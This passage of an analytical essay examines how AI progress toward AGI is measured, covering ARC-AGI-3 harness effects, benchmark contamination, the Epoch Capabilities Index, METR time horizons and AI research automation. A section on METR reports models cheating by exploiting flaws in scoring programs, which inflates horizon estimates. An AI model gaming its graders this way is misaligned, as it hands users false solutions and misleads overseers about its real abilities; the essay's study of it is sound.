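The table shows scores rising on one hard test after another, but the low starting scores were guaranteed because test designers pick tasks that current models fail. Sarma and colleagues observe that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the usual span at one to three years. Benchmarks were saturating like this long before anybody seriously claimed to have built AGI, so the saturation of one more hard test has a likelihood ratio not far above 1.

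The speed at which models beat ARC-AGI-3 is more surprising, but not completely so. In July 2026, the best score on the official leaderboard was 7.8%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, up from 0.43% for GPT-5.5 three months earlier. Alberto noted at the time, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, that the benchmark would be saturated by the end of the year if the trend continued.

### Astra's two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra two scores on the same private games, 62.7% and 99.9%. Only the harness differed, particularly in what information the model could retain.

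OpenAI had investigated this in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's poor showing. Its models produce private reasoning before each reply or action, and OpenAI's products keep that reasoning in the conversation. The official harness discarded it after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI turned on one setting that retained the reasoning and another, called compaction, that summarised long histories instead of cutting them off. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens (the units of text a model produces).

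ARC Prize now tests models both ways. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between actions and uses compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
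| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly matters. Astra scores 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than it does in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The best run with the adapter also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 in the Standard harness. Much of Astra's difficulty in the Standard harness therefore came from having to rebuild its understanding of a game from its own notes.

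The Standard figure is the right one for comparisons over time or between companies because the test conditions stay the same. On that basis, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra in about two months, which is a large gain. Much of the press instead compared 7.8% with 99.9%, which combines the gains from a better model and a better harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did this. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% is easy to misread in the same way. Faisal notes that that score depended on the provider adapter, so the comparable score for its predecessor is 99.9%, and the improvement is 0.1 percentage points.

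But the Standard figure may not be the better guide to AGI. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions. Under the economic definition of AGI, however, the relevant system is the one people would use. OpenAI's customers use its models with retained reasoning and compaction, so 99.9% is the fairer description of what Astra can do in these games.

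It would be different if the harness contained the solution. At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, researchers found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known environment with a harness hand-built for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, rules out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that any customer can use. He concedes that using different settings for different companies may make comparisons unfair, but he thinks this is tolerable if testers report the settings and the cost.

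### Where scores mislead

The tasks in a benchmark, like the harness, can make a model look better or worse than it is. A test is contaminated when its problems or answers are in a model's training data, so that the model can recall a solution instead of working it out. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI's audit of that benchmark found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training. A contaminated score can accurately record how many problems the model solved, but it overstates how well the model would do on new ones. Sarma and colleagues recommend replacing questions every month, generating them at the moment of testing, or keeping them under strict access controls.

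Faulty questions usually have the opposite effect, lowering scores. In the same audit, OpenAI examined the 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. When a test wrongly rejects sound alternatives, a model that remembers the expected fix can still pass, so the benchmark rewards memory over skill.

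Such errors matter most when scores are high, because they make up a growing share of the questions models still get wrong. GPT-4.1 missed 9.8% of the questions on MMLU, and if it missed all the faulty ones, they accounted for about two-thirds of its failures. Carefully written benchmarks can also contain errors. Epoch AI's corrected version of FrontierMath, released in June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

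Developers can also train towards a test without seeing its questions. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, up from the previous official record of 7.8%, and ARC Prize attributed the gain to stronger logical reasoning. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises the possibility that training on similar puzzles contributed, which Anthropic could have done because it developed the model after the benchmark's format became public.

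Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games run by Guanghan Ning, provides some evidence for this. Opus 5 scored 43.4 there, level with two other models, and improved on Claude Opus 4.8 by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on genre-specific data, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. One private benchmark is weak evidence, and real gains in reasoning could also be uneven. Still, the right way to check a record score is with a second test that developers haven't seen.

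Even a clean test with correct questions may have poor construct validity, meaning that it does not measure well the ability it is supposed to measure. A person's score of 90% on MMLU would be a sign of general intelligence, and we would confidently expect that person to be able to learn a simple computer game. Frontier models have scored between 88% and 93% on MMLU since 2024, but in March 2026 every one that ARC Prize tested scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of such games. Inferring general ability from knowledge works reasonably well for people, but it failed for these models, even though their knowledge was real.

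ARC-AGI-3 may have a similar weakness. ARC Prize points out that the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and that the benchmark doesn't represent real-world complexity. Lee argues more broadly that most benchmarks consist of well-defined, self-contained tasks with easily checked answers, whereas at work it is often unclear what needs doing, other people are involved, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

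### Chollet's criterion

Given these problems, perhaps no single test can reveal AGI. Chollet has proposed that the telling sign will instead be when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. This avoids several of the problems above. When AI systems saturate a test, its designers look for another, and a developer can't train towards a task that nobody has thought of yet.

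ARC-AGI-3 was an attempt to find tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI, and in March 2026 it succeeded. Untrained people could solve all 135 environments, while the best model scored 0.37%. ARC Prize wrongly expected that models would still need more trial and error than people once they began solving the games. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. A gap remains in the Standard harness, so whether these games are still hard for AI depends on which harness one considers fair.

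Beating ARC-AGI-3 could not satisfy the criterion, which requires that a search for its successor fail. ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Most people would find both extremely hard, so a benchmark that tested them would not measure Chollet's gap between what is easy for people and what is hard for AI. The change of direction might suggest that good puzzles of the old kind are getting scarce, but it might also just reflect what the designers now find interesting.

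Outside the puzzle format, one remaining candidate for a task that is easy for humans but hard for AI is learning the routines of a new job over several weeks. Ordinary employees manage this, and it depends on long-term memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero. Nobody can turn it into a cheap, repeatable test, which exposes a weakness in the criterion. People might stop producing tasks that separate humans from AI because none are left, or because the remaining ones take too long and cost too much to run.

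The criterion also gives little warning, since the search fails only when AGI has more or less arrived. A more practical version would track how quickly AI systems master each new test. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 99.9% in about six months, much faster than on earlier benchmarks. If systems mastered tests from independent designers just as quickly, in formats that developers hadn't seen, that would be better evidence than any individual score.

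### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Individual benchmarks saturate so quickly that a chart of any one of them covers only a short stretch of AI's history. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the method, and some of its researchers helped write it, but Epoch AI owns and runs the index.

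The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives every model one number, its ability, and every benchmark two, its difficulty and its slope. A logistic function then predicts the model's score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how sharply the score changes around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4, show the effect. In WeirdML, a model has five attempts to submit working code without outside tools.

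| Model's ability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 35 more points of ability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. The formula also reproduces saturation. The expected ARC-AGI score rises 47 percentage points as a model goes from 140 to 150 on the index, but only about 4 as it goes from 160 to 170.

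Epoch AI estimates all the numbers, including the difficulties, together from the scores. Models that have been tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together. If one model has scores on benchmarks A and B and another has scores on B and C, their results on B show how the two models compare, which in turn shows how A compares with C. Since November 2026 the index has used a Bayesian version of this procedure, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, because scores near the extremes contain little information.

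Epoch AI finds that the best score on this scale has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8.

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that progress sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, and warned that estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. That is five months before the first reasoning models, which seems odd if they caused the acceleration. A likely explanation is that these models brought a one-off jump as well as a faster trend, since a trend line that can bend but not break tends to bend before such a jump. The exact month probably deserves little weight.

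Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures for signs of acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizons, a mathematics index and an index built from WeirdML. The first three showed strong evidence of a speed-up. The WeirdML index did not, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect. The three that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and developers can therefore train models by rewarding correct results. Epoch AI cautions that AI progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to check. This seriously limits the measures' use in forecasting AGI, which has to cover most kinds of work.

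Extending the line can't show when AGI will arrive, because no point on the scale stands for AGI. The scale also has no maximum and no agreed human level. Its numbers are arbitrary, since the formula would predict exactly the same scores if Epoch AI doubled every ability and difficulty and halved every slope. Epoch AI fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, and says that absolute values are "meaningless by themselves". The values also change when new data comes in, and Gemini 3 Pro has been at both 154.0 and 153.1 in different editions.

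Translating an index value back into expected test scores is less useful at high values. A model at 150 should get about 72% on ARC-AGI. At a much higher value, the prediction would be close to 100% on every benchmark now in the index, and an observer could learn nothing from it about the abilities those benchmarks leave out. The index also shares the benchmarks' other faults, including developers' habit of optimising for popular tests, and a specialised model can score low on it even if that model is excellent in its own field.

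So another year of 14-point growth in the index would be weak evidence that AGI is near. A further acceleration would be stronger evidence, especially if it appeared in work that computers can't easily check. In November 2026, the top two models on the index were Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee when it tried them on its own work.

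## The length of tasks AI systems can complete

METR's time horizon measures AI ability in a familiar unit, the time a task takes a person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The Epoch Capabilities Index, by contrast, has no natural units, so readers can't tell from a 14-point gain what a model has become able to do. METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, and its chart of rising horizons has become one of the best-known pieces of evidence about AI progress.

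The horizon describes how difficult a task is, though people often take it for the length of time a model can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A task also has to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes another fault.

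### How METR calculates a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person 30 seconds or less. Another 97, from a collection called HCAST, take between a minute and 30 hours. The other seven, from a collection called RE-Bench, are eight-hour problems in machine-learning research.

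| Time for a person | Example |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data between formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster |

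The researchers then paid professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and timed them. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is four hours (the square root of 2 × 8), so a very slow attempt counts for less than it would in an ordinary average. The researchers had no timings for 21 tasks, so they estimated those lengths themselves.

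Failed human attempts don't count towards a task's length, and on HCAST and RE-Bench only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. An AI system with a 50% success rate therefore does about as well as the professionals did on these tasks, though people might persist longer in their own jobs than on contract work.

Each model attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks scored on a scale, the researchers set the pass mark at human performance. They gave similar tasks less weight, so a family of nine tasks counted as three.

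The last step fits a curve to each model's results:

probability of success = logistic(slope × (log₂ horizon − log₂ task length))

METR's formula is the same as the one behind Epoch AI's index, with the logarithm of the horizon as the model's ability and the logarithm of the task length as the difficulty. But METR measures difficulty by timing people rather than estimating it from the models' scores, so its results are in hours.

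Each doubling of the task length takes 1 off the difference in brackets. For a model with a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, the curve gives these probabilities:

| Task length | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 86% |
| 3 hours | 77% |
| 6 hours | 65% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 35% |
| 48 hours | 23% |

METR also publishes an 80% horizon. The logistic function reaches 80% when its input is about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4). Dividing by the slope of 0.6 gives 2.3, so the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings shorter than 12 hours. That is a factor of about 5, which gives about 2.4 hours.

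Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The gap was much wider for Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizons were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. That is a factor of nearly 11, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.4. Some of that gap may be noise. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and tested how well different curves predicted results held back from the fitting. A single slope shared by all the models predicted better than a separate slope for each on 11 of 12 measures.

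Many jobs need more than 80% reliability. With a slope of 0.6, the formula gives a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours a 99% horizon of under four minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The four-minute figure therefore extrapolates the curve into a range where nobody has checked it.

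A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. METR found that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which kind of task they had could know whether to rely on the model far more or far less than the 50% suggests.

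### The series and its doubling time

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours (upper limit above 20) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |
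| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The ranges in brackets show METR's statistical uncertainty. The values also come from different editions of the test, and the choice of edition can change them considerably. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the estimate rose to 3 hours 34 minutes. By April it had fallen to about three hours.

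That last change probably comes from a correction METR made on 3 March 2026, when it fixed a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that pulls fitted values away from extremes. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the fix lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. It probably also explains why METR's Joel Becker remembered a figure of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 rather than the published 12. A 20% reduction amounts to about six weeks of progress at a doubling time of four months, and is small compared with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

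Kwa and colleagues have more confidence in the trend than in any single horizon. Tasks of the same length vary widely in how hard they are for AI, so a suite that happens to contain easy ones raises every model's horizon together. The line moves up, but its steepness hardly changes. How fast the horizon doubles, however, depends on where the line starts and which tasks it uses:

| Data | Doubling time | Growth per year |
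|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original suite | 207 days (166 to 240) | 3.4 times |
| 2019 to 2025, enlarged suite | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023, enlarged suite | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024, enlarged suite | 89 days | 17 times |
| SWE-bench Verified, late 2023 to 2024 | About 70 days | 37 times |

Every row except the last uses METR's own tasks. The last uses SWE-bench Verified, for which Kwa and colleagues relied on existing estimates of how long the repairs would take an engineer who already had a few hours' familiarity with the code. They suspect that these estimates are too low, especially for the easier tasks, which would widen the range of task lengths and make progress look faster than it was. In the same paper, the doubling time for 2024 models on METR's tasks was 143 days, about twice as long as on SWE-bench Verified.

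The other rows do suggest that progress sped up, but the shortest periods depend on only a few models. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled twice in six months, from three hours to 12. Given the uncertainty in the Opus 4.6 estimate alone, the true number of doublings could be anywhere from 0.8 to 4.5. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share of developers' spending on computing power.

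The models' mistakes also changed as horizons grew. Kwa and colleagues reviewed 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. In 12 of its runs, GPT-4 repeated an action that had already failed, while o1 did so in two. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with eight for GPT-4. The two samples aren't directly comparable, since o1 was failing at harder tasks. Still, recovering from mistakes is useful in most kinds of work, so the drop in repeated failed actions is modest evidence that a rising horizon reflects more than better programming knowledge.

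METR has found that time horizons outside software follow similar exponential trends, but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The economic definition of AGI requires long horizons in most other work as well as in software, so the fields where AI lags would determine when AGI arrives.

### Problems at the top of the scale

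Most benchmarks saturate when scores approach the maximum. A time horizon has no maximum, so saturation instead makes the estimate much more uncertain. To locate the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model mostly fails. The enlarged suite had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the 14.5-hour estimate to about eight or 20 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated, and in May METR added a warning to the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

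The human completion times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that experts estimated the length of 29% of the tasks in the enlarged suite, because METR couldn't obtain enough valid timings. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that these estimates are more common among the long tasks. She doesn't take the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 literally.

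This kind of error can distort the trend in horizons as well as their level. If every task took half as long as METR thought, every horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. If experts overestimated only the longest tasks, only the newest models' horizons would be too high, and progress would seem to accelerate when it hadn't. Measuring the times properly is expensive. Lee calculates that METR, which pays programmers at least $50 an hour, would spend at least $8,000 on one attempt at a 160-hour task. He also doubts that many experienced programmers would take several weeks away from their jobs to do it.

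Even an accurate task time depends on whom METR measures. The people it hires are new to each task, much like freelancers or employees in their first week. In an experiment with real repairs to METR's own software, contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. If the same ratio held more widely, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to 40 minutes to 2.4 hours of work for someone who knew the code well. The experiment was small and involved only one organisation, so the exact ratio deserves little weight, but the difference matters because most salaried work is done by people who know their surroundings.

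Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem with shorter tasks. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced this straight line with a flexible curve and found it nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. A 20-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a three-minute one, so a slightly better model can complete much longer tasks within this range. Going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

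GPT-4 had a horizon of four minutes and o1 had one of 40 minutes, so much of the apparent progress between them fell in the flat range. Doubling times that start in 2023 may therefore exaggerate how fast ability grew in those years. Above 30 minutes the relationship is close to METR's straight line, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons themselves grew exponentially. They recommend repeating the check whenever METR adds longer tasks, because the line may not stay straight.

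Cheating has become an even larger source of uncertainty. A model can sometimes pass a task without doing it, for example by exploiting a flaw in the program that scores it. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, which several people then review to decide whether to change the score. METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol gives horizons of 11.3, 71 and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scores the runs in which the model cheated. The highest figure is 24 times the lowest, a difference of about four and a half doublings, or 18 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

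Counting every cheating run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting them all as failures assumes it couldn't have done the work honestly, which nobody knows. Neither extreme therefore seems right as a measure of ability. The low figure is the safer guide for someone deciding whether to give the model a real task, because a false solution is a failure even if the model could have found a correct one.

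### Witkin's criticisms

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He first objects that the tasks are unrealistic, drawing much of his evidence from METR itself. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a program can score every task, that no task involves working with or against other agents, and that few involve scarce resources or severe consequences for a single mistake. The task environments also mostly stay the same until the model acts, whereas real workplaces change in the meantime.

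Kwa and colleagues turned such differences into 16 "messiness" factors and used them to rate every task of a minute or longer. No model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of these tasks. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result, because these tasks most resemble real work.

METR agrees that models do worse on messy tasks, even when the tasks are equally long. It also found that success rates drop substantially when people assess the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. But Kwa and colleagues found that performance on the messier half of METR's tasks was improving at a similar rate, with no sign of a plateau. If horizons on messy work were eight times shorter (a figure invented for illustration) but also doubled every four months, they would lag by three doublings, or one year. The similar trend is a good reply to the claim that the chart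 is uninformative, but it only covers models up to early 2025, and even the messier tasks were ones that a computer could mark.

Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. About 34% of all HCAST tasks have public solutions. He identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families that METR used, and found that 11 had public solutions and another ten had public tasks without public solutions. Memorised answers would raise success rates on only some tasks, which would make the horizons harder to interpret. They could also steepen the trend if newer models had memorised more of them. METR's experiment on its own software is some evidence that memorisation doesn't fully explain the results, because the models had not seen those repairs and still performed about as the contractors' times would predict.

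Witkin's most serious criticism is of the human timings. METR's staff recruited the 140 HCAST participants mainly through their professional network, and the participants made 563 attempts, about four each. For the 97 HCAST tasks on the chart, he estimates that METR had around three successful timings per task, many of them from the same people. He considers it unscientific to generalise from so few people recruited from one social circle.

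He also objects that METR paid participants $50 to $100 an hour, which rewarded them for working slowly. But METR also gave the fastest person on each task a bonus equal to their hourly rate times the average time everyone spent on it. On a task averaging four hours, someone paid $75 an hour would get a $300 bonus for being fastest, compared with $75 for taking an extra hour. The bonus should have discouraged people who thought they could win from working slowly, but not those who had already fallen behind.

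Witkin is right that three timings are weak evidence of how long an average engineer needs, but this matters less for the trend than he suggests. Random errors in individual tasks partly cancel out across a whole suite, and a bias that affects all tasks equally moves every horizon by the same factor. Some biases also work in opposite directions. Hourly pay would make the times too long and overstate the models' abilities, while recruiting graduates of leading universities and ignoring failed attempts would tend to make the times too short. His criticism applies more strongly to statements such as "this model can do 12 hours of an engineer's work", which depend on the horizon's absolute length.

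In January 2026, METR published the note *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, in which Thomas Kwa responded to misinterpretations of the measure. He acknowledged that METR's choices about human timings could change a horizon by more than a factor of 1.25. He also pointed out that developers can train their models on any task that a computer can grade, so a test built from such tasks tends to overstate how well the models do elsewhere, a problem that better sampling can't solve.

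### METR's update of November 2026

METR published a new set of tests on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models for abilities relevant to accelerating AI research. According to the rest of its title, those abilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite has tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

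*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks the best models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate that would increase it tenfold in a year.

The older figures roughly match the reported rate. If a working week means 40 hours, the horizon grew from 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February to 40 with Astra in September, which is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or about one every four months. The match could be partly luck, because the two figures come from different suites and the earlier one was very uncertain.

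Progress has also been faster than METR's own staff expected. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March she thought her forecast had been much too conservative. The expected slowdown from reinforcement learning had not appeared by November.

Sarma and colleagues thought planners should revise their longer timelines once AI could complete software projects lasting several weeks. A horizon of one working week is still short of that. If Astra's 50% horizon is 40 hours and its slope is 0.6, it would succeed on about 28% of three-week tasks, and its 80% horizon would be about eight hours. The tasks used to measure the horizon are also cleaner than most software projects.

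The new suite's longer and more open-ended tasks make it more realistic, which responds to one of Witkin's criticisms. They don't help with the criticism of the human sample, because each additional hour makes it more expensive to time several people on the same task. The reported task lengths are estimates, and an error in them would directly affect the newest horizons.

METR also tested judgement, which its earlier suites had largely left out. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to tasks that require judgement, such as choosing a research direction, because success is often poorly defined or slow to confirm. In one new task, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

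METR designs evaluations, so its staff are well qualified to judge this task, and an automated AI researcher would have to do similar work. But usefulness to an expert is a demanding standard, and how much the failure counts against the models depends on how many first drafts by human researchers would pass the same reviewers. Scoring philosophical arguments is less like AI research, and people disagree about which arguments are good, so that result depends more on whose judgement METR treats as correct.

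Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's time horizons greatly overstate what AI does inside companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded on only 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours.

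The judgement tasks may be a better indicator of AGI than another doubling of the horizon. Most people on both sides of the argument expect the horizon to keep growing for a while, so the next doubling has a likelihood ratio not far above 1. If METR's researchers started to adopt evaluations designed by models, people who think progress is confined to work a computer can check would find that much harder to explain.

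## How much of AI research AI systems do

Designing an evaluation, which models do in METR's judgement tasks, is a small part of AI research. Research automation is the use of AI systems for any part of AI research and development. Newman and the RAND report by Sarma and colleagues both rank it first among signals of rapid progress. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that many forecasts of explosive progress depend on it. If the loop that Amodei describes began, AGI could arrive much sooner than one would expect from growth in computing power and research staff.

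This indicator is informative even if no such loop develops. AI research is skilled, well-paid work, so a system that does it meets part of the economic definition of AGI. But AI research also suits AI better than most work does, because it happens on computers, the people who train the models know it better than any other job, and programs can check many of the results. Agents that did all of a laboratory's research might still do badly in jobs without those advantages.

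### The stages of research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides research into stages, from choosing ideas through designing and running experiments to analysing the results. It includes writing code in designing experiments, but coding should be a separate stage because companies publish so much about it.

OpenAI has released the most detailed measurements. In its September 2026 post, it described using an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them and to estimate how long a person would have needed. In November, OpenAI published success rates for tasks that agents completed on their own. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) and a Russian-language report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), give more figures from the same update. The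 rows below include both broad categories and specific tasks.

| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

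The result for coding is poor, given that AI is supposed to excel at it. But rewriting a large, delicate system may be harder than monitoring a run, so the gap between the two tasks doesn't necessarily mean that agents are poor programmers.

AI companies have handed the choice of research questions over to AI systems less than any other stage of research. Chan and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. At Anthropic, according to gentic.news, the best model's proposal for the next step in a research session beat the human's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The April figure is modestly above parity (50%), but choosing the next step is a smaller decision than choosing the project.

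In OpenAI's September data, high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text its agents produced. A good plan can be very short, so interviews are a better guide than its share of the text. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that researchers in pre-training, the first and largest phase of training a model, credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of these researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

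Evidence about AI systems designing experiments is little more than expert opinion. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents plan experiments poorly, and Kirgis and colleagues found the same in the trial described below.

Code is easier to test. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark of very long programming tasks from Epoch AI and METR. AI systems completed some tasks that would take a person about a week, but not the hardest ones. These results contrast with the 25% in the table, but benchmark tasks come with a clear specification and a way to check the answer.

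Agents have also become much better at running experiments. Anthropic cites a benchmark in which a system must reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. Success rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. At OpenAI, several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. This is only an anecdote, but what researchers do when they need help is harder to distort than what they say about AI.

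Analysis, which includes interpreting results, is in the middle of OpenAI's table at 58%. The category can cover anything from plotting a graph to deciding whether a hypothesis has failed, and the latter caused the worst problems in the trial by Kirgis and colleagues.

### Seven metrics and their weaknesses

No single measurement covers all these stages, so Chan and colleagues propose tracking several together. The table lists seven of their metrics for judging how much of the research AI does.

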